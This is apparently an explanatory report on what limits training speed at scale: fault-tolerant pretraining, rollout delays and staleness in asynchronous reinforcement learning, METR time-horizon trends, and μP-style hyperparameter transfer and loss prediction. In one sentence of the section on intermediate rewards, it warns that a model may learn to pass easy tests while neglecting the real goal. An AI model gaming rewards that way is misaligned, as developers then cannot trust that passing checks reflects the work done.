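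Researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens while simulating the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work. With ordinary data parallelism, it spent 58%, even when training could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Using independent groups would therefore shorten the same training run by about a third. The two methods produced almost identical average scores on text tests, at 69.8 and 69.7.

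The benefit would be smaller if chips failed as rarely as Meta's did. The simulation assumed that each chip fails about once a year, which is about six times the rate of unexpected interruptions per chip during Llama 3.1's training. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have about as many failures as a simulated cluster of 200,000. For simulated clusters of 150,000 to 300,000 chips, the useful share was 96–98% with eight groups and 80–88% without them.

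Douillard and colleagues also tested whether extra chips could speed up a run that had already started. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and raised the number to 16 groups for half of the computation. The run took 62% as long as it did without the extra groups, almost exactly what a perfect division of the work would give. With ordinary data parallelism, the extra chips cut the time only to 80%, because moving the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients with them took time. At least for a small model, a developer that gets more chips partway through a run can use them to finish it sooner.

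## What makes reinforcement learning slow in wall-clock time

Pretraining takes millions of short optimizer steps, whereas RL typically takes hundreds or thousands of much longer ones. For instance, each RL step for *INTELLECT-3* took about 25 minutes. RL steps are slow mainly because the model has to produce its own training data by attempting tasks.

### One update, stage by stage

Suppose a model is learning to fix bugs in software. One update goes like this:

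1. The training software starts an environment for each task, a sealed copy of the project with the programs needed to run it.
2. The model reads the task and writes an action, such as a command, one token at a time.
3. The environment carries out the command and returns the output. The model reads it and writes the next action, and so on until it finishes or reaches a limit.
4. A program scores the rollout, for example by running the project's tests.
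5. Once enough scored rollouts have arrived, the training chips calculate the gradient and update the parameters.
6. They send the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts, and the cycle starts again.

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed this cycle for a model with 8 billion parameters on 32 Nvidia H800 chips. When nothing failed, an update took 366 seconds on average. Writing tokens took 54% of that, training 23% and starting the environments 15%. When some environments failed to start properly, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the rollout time.

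Rollouts usually take up most of the wall-clock time in reinforcement learning. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for models with 14 billion parameters, rollouts took 66–72% of the time, scoring 5–13% and training 21–23%. *PEARL* (2026) reports 81.8% for rollouts on a software task, even though four times as many chips were assigned to rollouts as to training.

Generating text is slower than processing existing text because each new token depends on the ones before it. In pretraining, chips can process all of a text's tokens at once, but in a reinforcement learning rollout the model has to generate its answer one token at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives a length of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for answers to hard reasoning problems. At 100 tokens per second, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes.

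Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency figures imply a rough minimum time for generating an answer. A model with 100 layers needs at least 1.8 milliseconds for each token's forward pass, half of the 3.6 milliseconds for a training step. An answer of 100,000 tokens would therefore take at least three minutes, and one of a million tokens at least half an hour, however many chips are used. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, can be faster, but only when the guesses are good.

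### The serial floor

In the strictest form of RL, every rollout must come from the current model. No rollout for the next update can then start until the present update is complete, and the update has to wait for its slowest rollout. So

duration ≥ number of updates × time of the slowest rollout.

A run of 1,000 updates on tasks that take four hours lasts at least 4,000 hours, or 167 days. More chips would let the developer attempt more tasks at once but would not make any single attempt much faster. A chip takes only slightly longer to write 64 answers at once than to write 32 (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025, *PipelineRL*), so spreading the same answers over twice as many chips saves little time.

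The floor drops if the developer accepts some staleness. If a rollout may be eight updates old when the software trains on it, the training chips can make eight updates while a four-hour rollout is in progress:

duration ≥ number of updates × time of the slowest rollout ÷ permitted staleness.

The run then lasts at least 500 hours, or about 21 days. The table gives the minimum duration of 1,000 updates for other task lengths and limits.

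| Slowest rollout | Current model only | Up to 8 updates old | Up to 64 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 21 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 5 days | 16 hours |
| 4 hours | 167 days | 21 days | 2.6 days |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 125 days | 16 days |
| 1 week | 19 years | 2.4 years | 109 days |

The minimum time for pretraining a trillion-parameter model was hours or days. The minimum for RL on long tasks can be far longer, even with far fewer updates.

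A developer could also use extra chips to shorten a run by making fewer updates, each based on more rollouts. This may work better in RL than in pretraining because RL gradients tend to be noisy. The largest critical batch size that McCandlish and colleagues found was for an RL system. As in pretraining, though, increasing the batch size beyond some point saves hardly any updates.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

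Rollouts for the same update vary widely in length. In the *RollPacker* measurements, three-quarters of responses ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. Chips that finish their short responses sit idle until the long ones are complete.

Gao and colleagues avoid much of this waiting while still using only rollouts from the current model. Their system starts 25% more tasks than it needs, with 25% more attempts at each, and keeps the ones that finish first. It puts slow tasks in a queue. When the queue holds a full batch, the system runs a round with only those tasks and waits for all of them to finish. In one test, one of these long rounds followed every four short ones.

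This scheduling alone made training 1.48 times as fast. With other improvements, the system was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as veRL, a widely used RL program, and its accuracy was nearly the same as with ordinary scheduling. Short rounds still discard the slowest attempts at the tasks they keep, so the model may learn slightly more from short answers than it otherwise would.

This kind of scheduling also lowers the minimum time set by steps that must run in sequence. The longest response in a short round was up to 8.9 times shorter than under ordinary scheduling. If four-hour tasks varied as much in length, the 167-day run would take about 48 days, but rescheduling would save nothing if every task took close to four hours.

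Another approach is to spread a long rollout over several updates. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this when training its model Kimi k1.5. Its software cut off the longest responses, kept the tokens already written, and let later versions of the model continue from there. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined these partial rollouts with starting extra ones. When 256 rollouts were needed, it started 512, paused the unfinished ones once 256 had finished, and resumed those first in the next round.

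In tests on eight chips with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, this raised the number of tokens generated per second by 22.5% on average. The gain was 31–37% with GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, and 9–11% with a variant called DAPO.

About 40% of the tokens in a typical update came from rollouts that an earlier version of the model had begun. Accuracy on a mathematics test was still 2.1 percentage points higher on average than in ordinary runs, though results ranged from 1.6 points worse to 12.8 points better. The average probably overstates the benefit, because some of the ordinary runs went wrong late in training, when their answers suddenly became very long. No rollout in these experiments needed more than five versions of the model. A rollout lasting hours or days might need many more, and Zhou and colleagues warn that relying on too many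 old versions might do harm.

### Training on rollouts from older models

In asynchronous training, some chips generate rollouts continuously while others train on the finished ones, so there are no separate rounds. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AReaL, one of the best-known asynchronous systems. AReaL limits staleness by controlling how many new rollouts can start. When new parameters arrive, it interrupts the unfinished rollouts, recalculates the intermediate results stored for each one, and continues them with the new model. Its learning rule also corrects for differences between the model that generated a rollout and the model being trained. *Relax* (2026) cites a speedup of up to 2.77 times for AReaL.

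Piché and colleagues go further by sending out new parameters after every optimizer step and keeping the stored results, even though an older model calculated them. The early tokens of a long answer can then come from a much older model than the last ones. They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using 48 chips to generate answers and 80 to train.

The model reached the same scores about twice as fast as with the conventional method, which generated enough answers for 32 updates, then stopped to train on them. Generating enough for 64 updates at a time would have kept the chips busier, but training then diverged. The speedup is approximate because the team estimated the conventional method's speed from a smaller set-up.

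Their analysis splits the speed of learning into two factors:

learning per hour = learning per rollout × rollouts per hour.

Asynchronous training raises the second factor at some cost to the first. One measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

(Σ*w*)² ÷ (*N* × Σ*w*²),

where *N* is the number of samples and *w* is the probability of a sample under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The result is 1 when the two models agree and falls towards zero as they drift apart. Some tokens in the experiment were about 50 updates old, yet the effective sample size stayed close to that of conventional training with eight updates per round. The later tokens in each answer were much fresher, which probably explains why such old ones did little harm.

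Adding chips to this system makes the staleness worse. Doubling the chips doubles the number of updates during a rollout, so by the time the rollout finishes, its first tokens are twice as many updates old. At some point the model learns so much less from each rollout that the extra updates bring no benefit.

Where that point lies seems to depend heavily on the system. Gao and colleagues tested staleness limits from one to six updates on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Raising the limit above one made each update at most 1.22 times as fast. With a limit of two, their 32-billion-parameter model improved faster at first but took slightly longer to reach the target score. They therefore use a limit of one by default. At that limit, a run of 1,000 updates on four-hour tasks would still take months.

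*Stale but Stable* (2026) also finds that training becomes less stable as rollouts get older. RL software normally limits how far one update can change a token's probability, but a single fixed limit works poorly across fresh and stale tokens. The paper proposes a tighter limit for the stalest tokens.

Developers can instead discard some of the oldest rollouts. For *INTELLECT-3*, Prime Intellect discarded any rollout that too many versions of the model had contributed to. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model is writing a rollout from the staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits for training. Filtering based on this distinction gave better results on mathematics than training on every rollout, and kept most of the time saved. But discarding the oldest rollouts tends to remove the longest tasks, which may be the ones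 the developer most wants the model to learn.

### Separate hardware for each stage

Different parts of an RL update need different hardware. Reading a long history of commands and outputs requires fast calculation, writing tokens requires fast memory, and most software environments run on CPUs. Gao and colleagues compared two H800 chips, which calculate quickly, with six H20 chips, which have faster memory and cost the same in total. The H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time in a game with many turns, but the H20s took 49–79% of the H800s' time on mathematics problems with long answers.

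The *RollArt* system assigns each task to the kind of chip that suits it, runs environments on separate processors, and scores rollouts on chips borrowed only when needed. Borrowing reduces idle time, since chips reserved for scoring were busy 7.4% of the time in one test. In another test, using those chips for rollouts instead cut rollout time from 158 to 77 seconds.

With 128 chips and a 32-billion-parameter model, *RollArt* was 2.05 times as fast as an improved synchronous system, 1.35 times as fast as a system that trained on the previous round's rollouts, and 1.31 times as fast as the team's own version of AReaL. The last two systems also overlapped rollouts with training, so most of *RollArt*'s gain over the synchronous system came from that overlap.

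Alibaba then used *RollArt* for a week on more than 3,000 chips to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, its coding product. The longest update took an hour and a half, and 1,000 updates of that length would take two months. Training chips spent up to 62% of an update waiting for enough rollouts to arrive, and removing the wait would, in the ideal case, have cut training time by 22%. Five times as many chips generated rollouts as trained the model, but the longest rollout always had more than 40 times the average number of turns.

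Other developers have described similar systems in 2026:

- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve production jobs with more than 80 million rollouts in total. The system used up to 8,576 chips for generating and 1,920 for training.
- *GLM-5* (2026), by Z.ai, uses fully asynchronous training for tasks with many turns. It starts an update as soon as a set number of rollouts has finished, and sends out new parameters after every few updates.
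- *DORA* (2026), by the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions of the model running at once, so that the version that began a rollout can also finish it. With thousands of chips and a model of about 500 billion parameters, this made rollouts up to 6.2 times as fast.

Running several versions of the model at once lets each rollout come from a single version, but that version is still out of date by the time a long rollout finishes. Meituan's figure covers only the rollout stage, so the whole run would have sped up by less.

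### Delays that more chips cannot remove

Most of the speedups above come from using chips that would otherwise sit idle. This helps a developer with few chips more than one with plenty, who can tolerate some idle chips. Piché and colleagues expect their method to gain less when chips are abundant. The speed of learning then depends on how quickly the model can write a single answer and how long the environment takes to respond.

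Engineering can make some slow environments faster. In Alibaba's production run, 7 of 60 updates had long delays because environments failed to start, mostly because of an overloaded network. Storing copies of the needed files closer to the machines brought more than 99.99% of start-ups under a minute. Updates also took 1.23 to 2.27 times as long when the software made all rollouts take their turns in step as when it let each proceed on its own, with the largest difference when response times varied most.

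The remaining time is spent waiting for the environment. A software task may take 50 turns, and if each turn needs ten seconds to run a program, the rollout spends over eight minutes waiting, however fast the model is. Faster processors would shorten the wait, as would more processors if a program's tests can run in parallel. Neither would help with a test that has to run for an hour to show whether a program leaks memory, or with an outside website that limits how often anyone can use it.

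Physical experiments are harder to speed up. A robot arm can only move so fast, and a cell culture may need a week to grow. A laboratory with a thousand cultures gets a thousand results in that week, but the model can't use them to design the next experiment until the week is over. If training can use data up to eight updates old, 1,000 updates on week-long experiments would take 2.4 years. If someone could build an accurate enough simulator, it could provide results in seconds.

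In other tasks, the model finishes its work long before the result is known. A model can write a sales campaign in minutes, but the campaign's effect on sales may take weeks to appear. Training on old campaigns with known results avoids the wait, but doesn't show how the model's own campaigns would have performed.

### Learning before a task is finished

The simplest way for developers to reduce these delays is to shorten the tasks. *Li²SAO* (2026) trains models on software problems with a limit of one hour and 300 turns per rollout. If each update uses only rollouts from the current model, 1,000 updates take at least 42 days with one-hour tasks, compared with 167 days with four-hour tasks. Developers can also cut a long project into parts, or start the model halfway through. This works only if skills learned on short pieces carry over to the whole project, where an early mistake may cause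 trouble much later.

Intermediate rewards shorten the wait for feedback only if they arrive during the task, for instance each time the model passes another of the project's tests. Partial credit awarded at the end gives the model more detailed feedback, but no sooner. Intermediate rewards can also reinforce the wrong behavior, since a model may learn to pass the easy tests and neglect the actual goal.

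A learned critic is a model trained to predict the final score from an unfinished rollout. If a rollout takes four hours, the software can train on the first hour immediately, using the critic's prediction in place of the final score. This doesn't eliminate the delay, because the critic has to learn from finished rollouts. Its predictions are also likely to be least reliable for tasks longer than any it was trained on, where a developer would most want to use it.

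A critic can also replace GRPO's comparison between attempts. GRPO scores each rollout against other attempts at the same task, so a finished rollout may have to wait for the slowest in its group. *Li²SAO* removes this wait by using a critic to learn from one rollout at a time. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also learns from single rollouts, but without a critic, and reports that this works in long asynchronous runs and with large models. It still needs each rollout to finish.

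### Why longer tasks have not slowed progress

In the spring of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* why AI progress still seemed fast, and was perhaps even speeding up, despite longer tasks. He recalled two reasons to expect a slowdown. A model may have to do days of work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each FLOP brings less feedback. Earlier gains had also relied on increasing RL compute by several orders of magnitude, which companies could not immediately do again.

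The contest drew over 600 essays, but the three in *blog prize winners* answer Patel's other questions, about philanthropy, national policy and how AI companies will make money.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had already put numbers on the first reason in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits of information, and late in training, when the model can already guess most of the text, each token still provides about 3 bits. In RL with a simple pass or fail, a whole rollout provides at most

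−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits,

where *p* is the model's chance of success. This comes to 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. If a rollout has 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late in pretraining. For the longest tasks that models could do in 2025, Ord guesses a million tokens per rollout and a gap on the order of a million.

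A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information per rollout. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 80 million rollouts, which would have provided at most 10 megabytes of feedback if each had been scored only as a pass or a fail. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens provides more than 5 terabytes at 3 bits per token.

A model can improve a great deal with very little feedback. In one of Piché and colleagues' runs, 2 million rollouts raised a model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 31.6% to 81%. The score for each rollout depended almost entirely on whether the answer was correct, which is at most one bit of information per rollout, or 250 kilobytes in total. The base model probably already had much of the necessary ability, and RL taught it to use that ability reliably.

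Ord says that his figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that some information, such as whether a program works, is worth much more than other information, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. He suggests that RL has succeeded because it makes models very good at the skills companies train, while doing less for their general ability. If so, newer models should show fewer abilities that nobody trained them for.

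Ord's argument is about how much compute it takes to get feedback, so it suggests that training is limited by a shortage of chips rather than by a minimum time that more chips can't shorten. A developer with a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand times as many rollouts and collect that much more information in the same time. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model would learn slowly if each project lasted a month and yielded only one bit of information. Running many projects at once would give the model many bits per month, but it would still have to wait a month for the first.

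Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, offers three answers to Patel's question:

- Companies may be using their chips far more efficiently, mainly by fixing mistakes. He repeats a story that an early GPT-4 run added up many small numbers with too little precision, which could have spoiled much of the computation.
- People judge intelligence badly once a model is about as clever as they are, so progress may have slowed without anyone noticing.
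- A model can become much more useful without becoming much more intelligent, for example by getting used to its tools or by not giving up on long tasks.

In *trust me bro just one more rl scale*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that a steady trend is usually the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. On this view, longer tasks may well make training harder, but progress has not slowed because other advances have made up for it. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it fits almost any steady trend.

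Measurements by METR, which evaluates AI systems, allow a partial test of these answers. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave estimates of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

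METR's correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, that is only about a month of progress, too little to turn a speed-up into a slowdown. Since METR measures this speed-up by completed tasks, Goedecke's point about human judgement can't be the main explanation. His other two answers fit the measurements well. A model that wastes less computation, or keeps working when an earlier one would have stopped, would complete longer tasks. Ord's idea fits too, because METR's tasks are mostly the kind of software and research work that companies train models to do.

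Time horizons could also grow without rollouts becoming equally long, if the leading companies train mostly on short tasks and the skills carry over to longer ones. METR measures time horizons by how long a person would need for a task, which is a poor guide to how long the model takes or how long its training tasks were. Alibaba's production run had responses of up to 46,000 tokens, which take under eight minutes to write at 100 tokens per second, and *Li²SAO* stops every rollout after an hour. The leading companies rarely publish the length of their rollouts, so this explanation remains a guess.

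Redwood Research wrote in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) that RL on longer tasks might eventually lengthen training runs, though not in the short term. METR's results can't yet show whether this has begun, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the minimum time set by sequential steps would matter most for tasks that take a model days.

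## Testing small before training large

A developer that commits most of its chips to a three-month run can rarely justify repeating it. If the learning rate turns out to be too high, or a new kind of layer doesn't help, a second attempt takes another three months. Developers therefore do most of their trial and error on small models that train in hours or days, and use what they learn to plan the large run.

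Small models save calendar time mainly because many of them can train at once. Suppose a developer wants to compare 100 combinations of settings. Testing them all on the full-size model would take 25 years if each run occupied the whole cluster for three months. If each test on a small model needs only 1/10,000 of the computation of a full run, all 100 can run side by side and together use about a day of the cluster's computation.

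Researchers often need the results of one round of tests to design the next, so some tests must still run in sequence. Twenty rounds of one-day tests take at least 20 days, however many models train in each round. The tests are useful only if the best choice for a small model is also the best for a large one, or if the difference is predictable.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

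Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses, such as the learning rate, unlike parameters, which training adjusts. Under standard settings, the best learning rate depends on the model's width, the number of values in each layer.

A layer of width *n* calculates each output as a sum of *n* products, each an input multiplied by a parameter. At first the parameters are random, so positive and negative products largely cancel and the sum grows only as √*n*. Standard settings compensate by making the initial parameters smaller in wider models. But the training updates depend on the inputs through the gradient, so the changes to the products tend to have the same sign and add up in proportion to *n*. The same learning rate can therefore change the output of a wide layer far more than that of a narrow one.

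*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang and colleagues, shows this with a tiny model that has one input *x*, *n* hidden values and one output. Its parameters are two lists of *n* numbers, *U* and *V*, and its output is (*V*·*U*)*x*, where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. One update adds *θU* to *V* and *θV* to *U*, where *θ* depends on the error. The output becomes

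(*V*·*U* + *θU*·*U* + *θV*·*V* + *θ*²*U*·*V*) × *x*.

Under standard settings, the entries of *U* have a variance of 1, so *U*·*U* is about *n*. The second term is then about 256*θ* in a model of width 256 and 8,192*θ* in one of width 8,192, so an update that suits the narrow model is 32 times too large for the wide one.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole model doesn't solve the problem, because one update changes the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) by the same amount at any width. A learning rate low enough for the other layers of a very wide model would leave the embeddings almost untrained.

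When Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier at different widths, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. The narrowest model's best rate gave very poor results on the widest model.

### Rules for changing the width

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, sets the initial variance and learning rate separately for each kind of layer, so that one update changes every layer's output by an amount that doesn't depend on width. In the tiny model, μP gives *V* an initial variance of 1/*n*², divides its learning rate by *n*, and multiplies the learning rate of *U* by *n*. The second and third terms are then both about *θ* at any width.

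The table gives the rules for a language model trained with Adam. "Constant" means that the value doesn't change with the width *n*.

| Part of the model | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | Constant | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden matrices | 1/*n* | 1/*n* | Constant | 1/*n* |
| Output layer | 1/*n* | 1/*n*² | Constant | 1/*n* |

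Widening a model from 256 to 4,096 therefore divides the learning rate of the hidden matrices by 16 and the output layer's initial variance by 256. An equivalent version keeps the output layer's initial variance and learning rate constant and instead divides the layer's output by *n*.

μP also changes attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. Attention multiplies two lists of *d* numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Standard models divide the sum by √*d*, which is right for unrelated lists. Training makes the lists correlated, so μP divides by *d* instead.

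A developer has to apply all the rules together, because a wrong setting for one layer changes the best settings for the others. Mistakes are easy to make, but finding them takes little compute. The developer can train models of several widths for a few steps and check whether the values in any layer grow or shrink with width.

The theory behind the method is incomplete. Yang and colleagues argued that μP should be the only set of rules of its kind that allows transfer across width, but according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof came in 2026 and covers only simple linear networks. For the method to be useful, the best settings must stop changing at a small width while the loss keeps improving at larger widths, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the large model. Experiments show that this happens, but Yang and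 colleagues could not explain why.

### Tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The small model had the same number of layers but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, which reduced it to about 40 million parameters. The team trained it 467 times with random combinations of six settings, including the learning rate and the size of the initial parameters. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion. The full-size model trained on 300 billion.

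Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the search cost

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 7%

of the full-size run. Testing the same 467 combinations on the full-size model would have cost 467 times as much as that run. The small runs were also short, because they used the same batch size as the large one and so needed between 1/75 and 1/19 as many optimizer steps.

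With the transferred settings, the full-size model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. On a range of tests, it performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favors the transferred settings, because the new run mistakenly used an older form of attention and also stored its numbers with less precision. μP may therefore explain only part of the improvement, but searching on a small model did find good settings for one 168 times larger.

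Copying settings without μP worked much worse. In tests on translation models and on BERT, an earlier kind of language model, the large model's training diverged, meaning the loss grew out of control.

### Depth, batch size and run length

Frontier models are deeper than small ones as well as wider. In a standard language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the total can grow with the number of layers. Rules for scaling depth multiply each layer's output by *L*^(−α), where *L* is the number of layers and α is between 0.5 and 1. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared α = 0.5 with α = 1 and found that only α = 1 kept the best learning rate stable from 2 to 128 layers, a range that includes the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B. They call the resulting rules CompleteP.

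In models with up to 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 12% less compute than μP to reach the same loss when each method used its best model shape, and 34% less in a model with 179 layers. A wrong learning rate did less harm when models trained on 20 tokens per parameter than in short test runs, so imperfect transfer matters less in realistic training.

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2025) proposes square-root rules for adjusting the learning rate when batch size or run length changes. A batch four times larger needs twice the learning rate. Merrill and colleagues applied the same rule when they doubled the batch size during training. Training on four times as many tokens at the same batch size needs half the learning rate. In the Apple experiments, the best learning rate did not transfer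 without these adjustments.

The run-length rule partly conflicts with *Tensor Programs V*, whose searches on 4 and 16 billion tokens found similar settings to be best. Under the rule, the best learning rate would halve from 4 to 16 billion tokens. A random search over a thousandfold range of learning rates might well miss a difference that small, but the effect could matter when a developer tunes on a few billion tokens and then trains on trillions.

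Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned the settings of 13 kinds of component separately, in a model with 50 million parameters. Random search worked badly because small changes in the settings could make training diverge, so they used an evolutionary method instead. It creates new combinations from the best earlier ones, so its rounds have to happen in sequence. With the best shared settings, the small model had to train 2.3 times as long to match the separately tuned one. The separate settings still helped in a run with about 600 times the compute, but the speedup fell to 1.32 times.

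The rules for depth are still in dispute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that α = 0.5 also allowed transfer, and did slightly better than α = 1 in their largest model. They also corrected an error in one of CompleteP's rules for Adam. That error had been enough to make their implementation fail the test with several widths.

Mixture-of-experts models need further rules, because widening the model also affects the experts and the router, the component that chooses among them. With the rules in *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025), the best learning rate still rises slightly with width. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) adds rules for increasing the number of experts, but they work only if each token still uses the same fraction of experts, so a developer that wants a sparser large model can't rely on them alone. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*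 (2026) proposes another set, so the rules aren't settled.

Settings meant mainly to stop a model from memorising its training data, such as dropout, transfer poorly because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. Yang and colleagues also found that the small model must not be too small. They suggest using a width of at least 256 and training it for at least 5,000 steps.

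All these tests were far below frontier scale. The large run in the GPT-3 experiment used about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/29,000 of Grok 3's compute. The largest run by Mlodozeniec and colleagues used about 1/40 as much compute as that GPT-3 run.

### Predicting the loss

Good settings don't tell a developer whether a large run is worth its cost. For that, developers train a series of small models with increasing compute, fit a curve to their losses and extend it. The usual curve is

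*L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *C* is training compute and *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constants *a* and *b* describe how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose three small runs give these results:

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.60 |
| 10²¹ | 2.40 |
| 10²² | 2.24 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is 0.8 times as much. If each further increase achieves 0.8 times the improvement of the one before, all future improvements add up to 0.64. That makes *c* 1.60 and *b* about 0.097. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the predicted loss is

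1.60 + 0.64 × 0.8⁴ = 1.86.

The largest of the three runs needs 1/10,000 of the final compute. On 1,000 chips like those in the earlier example of a 29-day run, it would take about seven hours.

Small measurement errors can greatly change the prediction, however. If the third loss were 2.25 instead of 2.24, the same calculation would predict 1.94. On the original curve, a run could reach 1.94 with about a sixteenth of the compute. Developers therefore need more than three runs, each with well-chosen settings. If the learning rate suits the smallest models better than the larger ones, the curve will predict too high a loss for the large run.

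OpenAI made the best-known prediction of this kind for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the curve to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It predicted the final loss shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's results. OpenAI described the prediction as highly accurate but didn't give a figure for the error.

OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in GPT-4's training data, and still used this measure for GPT-4.5. Public tests are less reliable because training data often contains copies of their questions. A change that helps a model memorise its data can then look like an increase in ability, as OpenAI staff pointed out in a recorded discussion quoted in *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts.

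### Abilities are harder to predict than loss

The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so it changes smoothly and chance has little effect on it. A test of ability may have only a few hundred questions, and answering each one correctly may require getting many things right.

Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the success rate for the whole task. Small models may never complete the task, which would leave researchers no trend to extrapolate to larger models.

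OpenAI partly avoided this problem when it predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming exercises. It fitted a curve to the average logarithm of the success rate. In the 50-step example, this logarithm is always 50 times the logarithm of the success rate for one step, so it changes in a simple way. But this method requires measuring very low success rates, and a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time needs about 200 attempts for each success. OpenAI used only exercises that every model had solved at least once in many attempts. The models used for this forecast had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, compared with at most 1/10,000 for the loss forecast.

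Researchers can also predict an ability in two stages. They first predict a model's loss on the correct answers to a test, then convert that loss to accuracy using the relationship between the two in other models. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models they used to make the predictions took 1% of the large models' compute. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the results. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, mostly because scores on those tests varied more by chance.

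An error of 7 points can be larger than the improvement a developer hopes for. These methods also cover only abilities that someone has thought to test. The OpenAI team says GPT-4.5 had many subtle abilities that nobody had expected, even though it regards predictable loss as a defining feature of the GPT models.

### Predicting the results of RL

For RL, developers want to predict success on tasks directly. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how success grows with compute. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than the kind used for pretraining:

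*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the success rate before RL, and *A* is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. *C*mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

The distinction between a high ceiling and fast early progress affects which method a developer should choose. The table compares two hypothetical methods that both start at 30% and have *B* = 1. Method X has a ceiling of 70% and gets halfway there after 10,000 GPU-hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 60% but gets halfway there after 2,000.

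| RL compute | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 50% | 55% |
| 90,000 GPU-hours | 66% | 59% |

A developer that compared the two methods after 10,000 GPU-hours and picked the leader would choose the worse one for a long run. Fitting curves to the early results could reveal this, if the data were good enough to estimate each method's ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues measured the model's success every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each problem. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when fitting the curve. In their longest test, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to predict its progress up to 100,000, and the results stayed close to the prediction. After repeating a shorter run three times, they estimated the margin of error for the ceiling at about 2 percentage points.

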